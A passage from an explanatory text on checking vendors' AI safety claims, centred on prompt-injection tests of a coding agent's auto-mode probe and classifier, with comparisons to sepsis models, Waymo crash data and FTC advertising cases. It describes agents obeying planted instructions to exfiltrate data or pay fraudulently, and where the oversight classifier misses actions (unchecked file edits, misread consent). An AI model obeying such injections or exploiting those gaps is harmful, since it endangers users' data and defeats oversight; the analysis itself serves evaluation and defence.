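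This is a good reason to give outsiders documentation and let the vendor comment on a draft, but not to let the vendor choose the attacks or remove results. If the hypothetical vendor thinks a tester has misused its guardrail, it can publish the correct settings and ask for another run.

Vendors also object that many outside testers have something to sell. Swept AI recommended its own product in its study of prompt injection defences, and several of Cylance's loudest critics were its competitors. A company that sells protection gains when other products look weak. Academics have a milder version of this incentive, because a paper that breaks a well-known defence attracts more attention than one that fails to.

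When a tester is biased, a reported failure is easier to check than a report of no failures. A rival that reports getting a message past the guardrail can hand over the message, and the vendor can send it again to see whether it gets through. Cylance's competitors had strong reasons to exaggerate, but anyone with the nine disputed files could run them. A friendly firm that reports finding nothing has no such message to hand over. The value of its report depends on how hard it tried, which the buyer can judge only from a record of who attacked, for how long and with what access.

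Checking that one message gets through doesn't validate an attack success rate. A rival that reports a 40% rate could have chosen its attacks after seeing which ones worked. The vendor can confirm that those attacks get through, but it would also need to see the failed attempts to judge whether 40% is fair.

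## A hard example: no successes in 720 attempts

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 720 prompt injection attempts against its coding agent had succeeded. The score looks like the bakery vendor's, but the test was much better. An outside company ran it, Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, and the same attacks worked against a competitor's product.

The agent is Claude Code, which reads files, runs commands and edits programs on a user's computer. During the test it ran in *auto mode*, in which software approves or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites the result as one reason for making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. By November it was the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

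### How auto mode works

Claude Code used to ask users for approval before it ran a command. They approved 97% of these requests, and Anthropic suspects that many users had stopped reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the two guardrails that replaced these requests. The first, a *probe*, scans the web pages, files and program output that the agent is about to read, and adds a warning if something looks like a planted instruction.

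The second is a classifier, an AI model that checks what the agent is about to do. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and withholds the material so that instructions planted in it can't reach the classifier. Suppose the bakery's owner asks for a summary of a price list and her assistant tries to order 500 sacks of flour. The classifier would receive her request and the order, but not the supplier's email that prompted the order. It should block the order because she hadn't asked for one.

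Some actions skip the classifier. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the agent could search files and edit any file in the project folder without a check. When the classifier blocks something, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### The test by Trajectory Labs

Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, a security start-up that works with leading AI companies. In its job advertisement *AI Red Teamer*, the company seeks people who have already jailbroken the most advanced models. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, an agent encounters planted instructions to do something irreversible, such as sending out private data or making a fraudulent payment.

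For comparison, Trajectory Labs ran the same scenarios on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a rival coding agent with a similar reviewer called Auto-review. The table gives these results, followed by three from Anthropic's own browser test, mentioned earlier. In that test, reported in the Claude Opus 5 system card, auto mode was the safeguard.

| Test | Model | Attack success without reviewer | Attack success with reviewer |
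|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, 72 scenarios | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 0% |
| Trajectory Labs, 72 scenarios | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |

The OpenAI figures include a positive control, which the bakery vendor did not have. With no reviewer, 137 of 720 attempts succeeded against Sol, so the attacks could work and the grader could recognise at least some successes.

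The 720 attempts are ten runs each of 72 scenarios, so the sample is smaller than it looks. If all the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.42%. Counting each scenario once, it is about 4.1%. Testing three Claude models doesn't lower this limit, because the scenarios were the same for all three. Ten runs are also too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. An attack that works one time in 20 would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time.

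Anthropic chose the tester and published the result itself, and Trajectory Labs appears not to have issued its own report. The announcement doesn't explain who or what graded the attempts. Trajectory Labs also has the usual interest in being hired again, although nothing suggests it went easy on Anthropic.

### What auto mode added

The weakest point is in the table's first row. With auto mode off and every permission check disabled, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time. That is less than one success in 720 attempts, so the figure must pool several models. If it pools the three in the table, with 720 attempts each, it comes to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and at least one model must have had a perfect score without auto mode.

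Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to stop. Across both settings, two of 4,320 attempts succeeded, both in the half without auto mode. Both would fall in that half about 25% of the time if auto mode made no difference, and about 44% of the time if it stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The result barely helps distinguish an excellent reviewer from a mediocre one.

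Anthropic advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model, because the test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions. This is also good advice because the model accounted for nearly all of the resistance. But the announcement puts the result under a heading about auto mode reducing the risk of prompt injection, so a hurried reader will credit auto mode with the lack of successful attacks.

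Claude Opus 4.7 would have been a better control. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against this older model, but the published results leave it out. If the attacks often worked on Opus 4.7 and auto mode then stopped them, the test would have shown what auto mode contributes.

Anthropic's browser test does have a control like this. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, and each of the 129 scenarios had ten attempts. About 406 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and one succeeded with auto mode on. Against Mythos 5, auto mode reduced the number of successes from about 383 to none. A mediocre reviewer could not have produced these results by luck, so they are much stronger evidence for auto mode than the 720 attempts.

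Anthropic built the browser test, ran it and graded it with its own program. Anthropic says that training never included the 129 scenarios and that attackers refined their attacks against the model. It doesn't say whether the attackers ever refined those attacks with auto mode running, as an attacker would now do. The outside test provides little evidence about auto mode, so most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own test.

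The system card also argues that the probe and the classifier "fail independently" because one acts on incoming text and the other on outgoing actions. Separate positions make shared failures less likely but, as with Knight and Leveson's programs, don't rule them out. Measuring how often both layers miss the same attack would show whether their failures are independent.

### The comparison with Codex

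The test can't show that auto mode is a better reviewer than Auto-review, even though the attack success rate was 0% with auto mode and 5.83% with Auto-review. Auto-review cut the number of successful attacks from 137 to 42, or by about 69%, while auto mode cut it from two to none.

The comparison between the models is sounder. The gap between 2 successes in 2,160 attempts and 137 in 720 is far too large to be chance, and a difference in the same direction appears with attacks from an independent source. On a Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against Sol. Opus 5 had no extra safeguards in that test.

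The exact figures for Codex may be out of date. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on July 17, and according to a footnote in the announcement, OpenAI had since released a new Auto-review that could change the results. In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review had a recall of 99.3% on one set of attacks and 96.1% on another. Those sets differ from Trajectory Labs' scenarios, so the numbers don't conflict with a 69% reduction, but a buyer who saw only the 99.3% would have expected a larger one. OpenAI also warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security.

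### More attempts

For auto mode and the models in the table, the 720 attempts were a static attack. Anthropic warns in the same system card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", and cites Nasr and colleagues.

The card's coding test suggests how much repeated attempts matter. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Without safeguards, at least one attempt against Opus 5 succeeded in 13 scenarios. With the probe on, at least one still succeeded in four scenarios, even though only 0.18% of all attempts did. At that average rate, a tester making ten attempts per scenario instead of 200 would have had a roughly even chance of seeing no successes.

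The coding test did not include auto mode's classifier, which might have stopped some or all of the remaining attacks. Shade had also practised on earlier models, so it was not fully adapted to Opus 5. Anthropic regards 200 attempts as generous to the attacker, since real attackers don't know the exact scenario and repeated failures may expose them. Earlier system cards included a bounty in which people attacked the newest model directly, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when Anthropic published its card.

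### How often the classifier misses

An injection succeeds only if the agent obeys it and auto mode then lets the action through. Because the newest Claude models rarely obeyed, the 720 attempts show very little about the second step. Other tests gave the classifier a dangerous action directly, and it never got a perfect score in those tests.

One came from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, along with recommendations. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested it again, using some attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the old version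 had caught.

The bakery vendor should have handled its 45 failures the same way. The gain on unseen attacks shows that Anthropic's engineers had fixed more than the specific examples they studied. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, misses fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% partly reflects attacks the engineers had studied, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for the unseen ones. If the miss rate on unseen attacks also started at 12%, the reported changes would bring it to about 8%.

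Apollo's account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), describes the kinds of test but gives no figures. Apollo also sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI agents (Apollo Research, *Apollo x Tailscale*, 2026), so it gains if customers worry about agents and if AI companies keep inviting it to test their systems. Neither interest is an obvious reason to invent a 7% miss rate, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish one. The attacks were deliberately malicious, and Anthropic cautions against applying the rate to ordinary use.

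Anthropic also compared auto mode with people. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved, and in six it allowed a command that the tester refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

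The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. That probably makes 13.6% too low for a developer guarding her own files, but the true figure would have to be more than six times as high to change the result. The 89% is less certain because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If there were only a few, the 1,053 sessions would mostly repeat the same tests, like the vendor's ten rewordings of each attack. The study also gives no false alarm rate.

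Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates exclude unflagged sessions, and people who turned on auto mode may have been doing different work.

In March, Anthropic had reported that the full system missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for dangerous actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number". In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

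In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the spring version for that weakness. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not, as if the bakery's owner said "clear out the old orders" without saying which ones counted as old. The requests led to 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe ones. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier.

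Among the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. It blocked about 30% of each, so its decisions on these requests gave almost no information about which actions were dangerous.

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. It doesn't contradict the 720 attempts either, because the requests in their test contained no planted instructions. Anthropic has changed the classifier several times since April, and the current version may do much better. But when a classifier misses 5.7% of one kind of dangerous action and 70.3% of another, a buyer needs to know which kind a test used.

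Outsiders also have trouble testing the classifier by itself. *Ajar* (2026), a study of several defences for agents, had to measure auto mode inside Claude Code because Anthropic has not released it separately. When Claude declined to propose a dangerous action, the classifier had nothing to judge, and the researchers had to exclude that case. The same problem occurred on a larger scale in Trajectory Labs' test, where the model's caution hid any weaknesses in its reviewer.

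### Stronger readings of the zero

Some people at Anthropic made stronger claims about the results than those in the announcement. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu, who had told him a few weeks earlier that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". A colleague of hers suggested that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta", meaning the combination, in one agent, of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to send information out. The press was a little more careful. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the system card's browser test, and explained that the 0% held only with auto mode on.

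A test with 72 or 129 scenarios can't establish that a product stops every attack. Later in August, an outside researcher reported that attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, in samples of five runs each, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. The samples are small, but a single successful attack is enough to disprove the claim that the product stops them all.

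The researcher had told Anthropic about the problem, and the company replied that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, Anthropic called it a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". That description is fair, since auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's own study, but it is a much weaker claim than many readers would take from "none of the 720 attack attempts succeeded".

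The report of no successes can still be accurate for the attacks it covers. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's point that the new finding was not a classic prompt injection, so it may fall outside the class that Trajectory Labs tested. That distinction wouldn't help a user whose files had been stolen. When a threat model covers only one way of hijacking an agent, buyers have to assess the others themselves.

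Willison had already accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another, and the study with 1,053 testers is good evidence for that. He wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved prompt injection but wanted more independent confirmation. His caution was reasonable even before the August finding, because Anthropic had cited only one outside test of auto mode against prompt injection, and the models in that test already resisted nearly all such attacks without it.

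How much auto mode improves safety also depends on what a user did before. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions had started with permission checks switched off, and for those users almost any competent reviewer is an improvement. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully. In August, the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

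## Replication by third parties

Suppose a rival vendor doubts the score of 700 out of 700 and asks a university to check it. The university could rerun the original 700 inputs, which would be a *reproduction*. Or it could write new attacks of the same seven kinds and see whether the guardrail blocks them too, which would be a *replication*.

A reproduction mainly checks whether the vendor reported its results honestly and did the arithmetic correctly. If the guardrail blocks all 700 attacks again, the vendor probably reported its test truthfully, but the university has learned nothing about attacks outside the suite. It has also repeated any mistakes in the test. For example, the script that counts an apology as a block will again pass the 14 replies that contained the recipe.

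A replication tests the claim that customers care about, but a bad result is harder to interpret. Suppose the guardrail blocks 610 of 700 new attacks. The vendor may have tuned it to the old suite, but the new attacks may also be harder, or the university may have set the product up wrongly. The university can check its setup by running the old suite first. If the guardrail still scores 700, a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the 90 misses.

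### What an outsider needs

| | Reproduction | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | The vendor's 700 inputs | New attacks, and the vendor's statement of what the guardrail should block |
| Grader | The vendor's script | A grader with known error rates |
| Settings | The strictness, policies and number of tries in the vendor's test | The settings that customers use |
| Version | The exact version the vendor tested | The version on sale, with a record of which one it was |

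The university also needs permission. Many companies' terms forbid users to attack their systems, and a tester who ignores the ban can lose the account mid-test. Permission can also bring better access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 up to three weeks of continuous access and let at least one of them use versions without the safety filters. It supplied early versions of the model as well as the final release candidates, and a result from an early version may not hold for the one that customers get.

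Hosted models make both kinds of check difficult, because the developer runs them on its own servers and can change them without notice. If the university's score falls from 700 in March to 688 in June, the cause could be a new model, a new filter around the old model, or chance. The developer can also dismiss a failed replication by attributing the failures to a version it has since replaced. Anthropic, for example, has changed auto mode's classifier several times since Ji and colleagues tested it, so anyone who repeats their test now may get a different result for that reason alone.

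Some developers let customers request a dated version of a model, which helps as long as the developer keeps it available and doesn't change the surrounding filters. A tester can also send the same 50 inputs at the beginning and end of a study to see if the responses have changed. If customers can download the guardrail, the university can keep a copy.

### Published and secret test sets

If the vendor publishes its suite, anyone can check it. Chouldechova and colleagues could find the faults in that set of 160 "harmful" prompts only because other researchers had published it. But publication contaminates the training data of later systems, and it may help attackers.

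*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants in Gray Swan's competition on concealed prompt injections produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. Gray Swan then tried 2,679 of those attacks on every model. The ones that had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Publishing them would give attackers ready-made attacks on the other 12 models.

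If testers keep a test secret, readers have to trust them. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained that outside organisations had tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, but that the wider research community couldn't corroborate the results. The British government's institute had published results for five models without naming them. A secret test can also leak, because a tester who sends it to a hosted model gives the company a copy. OpenAI offered to keep no data from its outside testers' work, where that was technically feasible.

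One compromise is to publish part of the test. FORTRESS, a benchmark of misuse that threatens national security or public safety, has 1,010 prompts written by human experts, and Knight, Deshpande and colleagues made 500 of them public. Outsiders can judge the quality of the public prompts, and testers can compare a model's results on the public and unpublished prompts for signs of contamination.

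Gray Swan gave the full competition data to two trusted holders, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both can run the complete benchmark themselves. Gray Swan publicly released the scenarios, the grading system and a small sample of attacks, as well as 95 attacks that had worked on an open Qwen model but on none of the closed models. It gave AI companies the attacks on their own models and on open ones so that they could train defences, and it held some data back for future tests.

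This arrangement is sensible, though the two institutes are not complete outsiders because they helped design the competition. Readers now have to trust that at least one of three organisations, two of which have no product to sell, would report a bad result.

Gray Swan also plans a new competition every quarter, with new scenarios. These solve the contamination problem but make scores hard to compare over time. If a model's attack success rate falls from 2% to 1%, the model may have improved or the new attackers may have been worse. Including one unchanged older model in every round would help show which.

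A *cryptographic hash* lets a vendor keep its test suite secret and later prove that the suite hasn't changed. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. The vendor publishes the string before it runs the test. Afterwards it shows the file to the university, which recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. If the vendor had deleted the 45 inputs that got through, the strings wouldn't match.

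The vendor could extend this to the results without revealing the whole suite. It would hash each of the 700 records (input, reply and verdict) separately, adding random characters to each so that an outsider couldn't confirm a guess at its contents by hashing the guess. After the vendor has published all 700 hashes, the university picks 100 records at random and asks to see them. The other 600 stay secret. If 14 of the 700 replies revealed the recipe, the sample would have about an 89% chance of including at least one of them.

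A hash can't show that the suite was any good, or that the vendor hadn't already tuned its guardrail on that suite. The vendor could also publish hashes for 20 suites and reveal only the one with a perfect score, so a buyer would need to know how many hashes it had published. For a downloadable product, a hash of the guardrail itself may be more useful. If the vendor publishes that hash before an outsider, such as a university, writes the attacks, the outsider can verify that nobody changed the product in between.

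### The Epic sepsis model

In one well-documented medical case, outsiders checked a vendor's figure and got a much lower one. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

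Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUC is the measure Fomin used for attack detectors, and guessing would give 0.50. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by researchers at the University of Michigan, found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospital.

The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

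The gap came largely from how sepsis was defined and alerts were scored, which corresponds to the grader in a guardrail test. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore earned credit for detecting sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and discounted alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

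Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. So an outsider who repeated Epic's analysis on Epic's records would probably have got the same figure, which would have falsely reassured hospitals.

One hospital's replication doesn't show how well the model works at others. Outside studies of the first model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so Epic's original range was achievable in at least one hospital, though not at Michigan. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

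In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital trains on its own records and which uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The outside researchers cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for these figures. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The first version's AUCs were 0.65 to 0.84 at the same health systems. The results confirmed Epic's figures, and the researchers included Singh and at least one other member of the 2021 team that had exposed the first version's problems.

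The new model still raises many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients than it expected. On Epic's recommendation, the researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. This removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site.

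The outside check of the second version appeared more than three years after its release. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

### Waymo's crash record

Epic's critics needed access to a hospital's records, whereas the driverless taxi company Waymo publishes much of what an outsider needs to check its safety figures, and its test cases come from real traffic. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets, or 0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77.

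Federal rules require Waymo to report every crash in which an airbag goes off or anyone alleges an injury, so the company can't quietly leave out its failures. Waymo publishes the identification number of each federal report and the category in which it counted the crash. An outsider can look up the reports, check the categories, count the crashes and divide by Waymo's mileage. The human benchmark comes from police records and public traffic statistics, so an outsider can rebuild that too.

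Some of the adjustments are debatable, but their effect is easy to calculate. Human drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

No national rule requires companies to report mileage, so outsiders have to trust Waymo's figure, and most of its competitors publish little or nothing. But Waymo's cars would have crashed as often as human drivers only if they had driven about 48 million miles instead of 271 million.

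The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded nonprofit, independently analyzed the federal reports from 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed duplicates and events that weren't really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. They read the remaining 736 accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each event to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

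The researchers applied a new grader to crashes that Waymo had also counted, so the study was neither a pure reproduction nor a pure replication. They found an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The IIHS has some connection to Waymo, whose website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners, but anyone who doubts the study can read the same reports.

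Results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76% lower than people's in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The rate was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's own measure shows its largest reduction in San Francisco, with 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both may be right. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report could explain the IIHS result there.

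Critics also say the comparison is incomplete. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the cars in the IIHS study had not driven on freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Waymo's cars also often drive empty, so fewer people are aboard to get hurt. Waymo's finding of 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment is less open to that objection. The record averages over many versions of the software, so the latest update may not be as safe as the earlier ones.

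Waymo also has a perfect score. It lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. But the same 100% is strong evidence in Los Angeles, where Waymo had no such crashes in 67 million miles and human drivers would have had about ten.

Even a willing guardrail vendor would find it hard to produce a record like this, because successful attacks are less visible than crashes. For example, the bakery may never learn that a competitor has its recipe.

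### One test for many vendors

To compare products, buyers need one outsider to give every product the same test. On December 1, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched an index that does this for AI models. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score that covered 56 models at launch and rewards them for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones about the same subjects.

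The index has five components. Four are versions of public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench), which developers could have trained on. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether common workarounds get past a model's refusals.

The combined score gives more weight to refusals than to helpfulness, so a buyer should look at both rates separately. If the average counted refusals double, a model that refused every request would still score 67 out of 100.

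Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any filters the developers run, but tests open models on its own machines without filters. It chose this setup because an attacker can download an open model and run it without protection. That is reasonable for judging misuse, but a business that added filters to an open model would be using a safer system than the one Artificial Analysis tested.

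The company drew up a list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, supported by more than 20 other organisations, including Cisco, Gray Swan, MITRE and Scale AI. These partners identified the harms that most concerned them, and the first version of the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Some of the partners build AI models or sell protection for them, so they have an interest in what the index measures. They also know a lot about the risks, and readers can see from the published list what they left out. The list omits bias, manipulation and data privacy, among other topics, because the right answer there depends on judgement or context. It also leaves malicious use of an agent's tools for later, so the bakery can't use the index to find out whether its assistant would order 500 sacks of flour on a stranger's instructions.

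Other outsiders measure the same products differently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private and reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For attempts to get help with chemical weapons, it reports 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The research group FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. A price may be more useful to a buyer than a block rate, because the buyer can compare it with what the secret is worth.

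## What the law asks of an advertised safety score

A small bakery can't hire a university to check its vendor's score, but in the United States advertising law gives it some protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, and its policy statement (FTC, 1984) explains how the ban applies to advertisements. A company must have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim about its product before publishing the claim. Lawyers call the supporting evidence *substantiation*.

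A company that advertises a claim before testing it has broken the law even if the claim turns out to be true. The FTC may consider later evidence, for instance when deciding whether to bring a case, but it doesn't let a company replace inadequate evidence with entirely new evidence. If a university's replication supported a vendor's claim six months after the advertisement appeared, the FTC might well leave the vendor alone despite the violation.

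A company must have at least the evidence its advertisement states or implies it has, so an advertisement that says "tests prove" requires tests that prove the claim. For claims that mention no particular evidence, the FTC weighs six factors: the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable.

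### Reading "700/700 blocked"

The vendor's log supports the literal claim that the guardrail blocked 700 inputs. But the bakery's owner could reasonably take the fraction to mean that the vendor tried 700 different attacks, that the guardrail would block new ones about as well, and that it would do so at the settings she will use. The vendor had 70 ideas for attacks, repaired the guardrail until it blocked them all, and tested it at the strictest setting.

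The FTC expects companies to know how people might reasonably interpret their advertisements and to have evidence for those interpretations in advance. It promises not to challenge an advertisement over an unreasonable interpretation. The vendor could therefore argue that no reasonable person would read "700/700" as a promise to stop every attack, but that argument would fail if the advertisement also said "complete protection".

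Leaving out the first run is harder to classify. In *Last Shill and “Test”-ament*, a guide to citing scientific tests in advertisements, the FTC warns companies against cherry-picking and says that anyone presenting a best case must make that very clear. A vendor that wrote 20 test suites and advertised the one perfect result would plainly be ignoring this advice. The invented vendor could correctly reply that its first score of 655 belonged to an earlier version of the product, but a buyer would still want to know that the engineers had repaired the guardrail using the same 700 inputs.

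The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing. The vendor therefore can't look up how many attacks its test needs, but three FTC cases give some idea.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sells a walk-through scanner called Express to schools and stadiums. The company advertised that visitors could pass through without emptying their pockets and that the scanner would find weapons. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarises the FTC's two charges. The first was that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity, and that at higher sensitivity settings, which caught more weapons, the false alarm rate reached 50%. Guardrail vendors face the same trade-off. A vendor that advertised its block rate at the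 strictest setting and its false alarm rate at the loosest would be describing performance that its product cannot deliver at any one setting.

The second charge concerned a 2021 test of Express by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Evolv promoted the resulting report as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to the FTC, Evolv had helped design the test, worked with the center to remove unfavorable findings, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences.

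NBC Chicago reported that Evolv released a 25-page report and withheld a 52-page one, which became public only because someone released it by mistake in response to a records request. In the longer report, the testers recorded that Express detected most guns but missed two very small handguns, and that it detected only 58% of knives. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, quotes the testers as advising "full-transparency to potential customers". A school that read only the short report would not have known about these weaknesses.

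Evolv settled in late 2024 without admitting or denying the charges. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars it from making claims about detection, false alarms or "testing, or the results of any testing" without competent and reliable evidence. Qualified people must have gathered and judged that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. The evidence must also be sufficient when considered with everything else known, so Evolv can't rely on a favorable report and ignore an unfavorable one.

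The order also gave certain schools 60 days to cancel their contracts, excluding those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying and those that had bought 15 or more scanners. No school got back what it had already paid, because the FTC sued under a provision that has covered only future conduct since a 2021 Supreme Court decision.

Evolv said in a statement carried by SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* that the FTC had challenged only the wording of its past marketing, not the "core efficacy" of its products. The order lets Evolv keep selling Express. But the first charge was that Express missed weapons at ordinary settings, which seems to be about the core efficacy of a weapons scanner.

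### IntelliVision's face recognition

IntelliVision sold face recognition software to manufacturers and other large customers. In its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC objected to four claims about the software: that it had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, that it was trained on millions of faces, that it had "zero gender or racial bias", and that its anti-spoofing technology ensured that a photo or video could not fool it.

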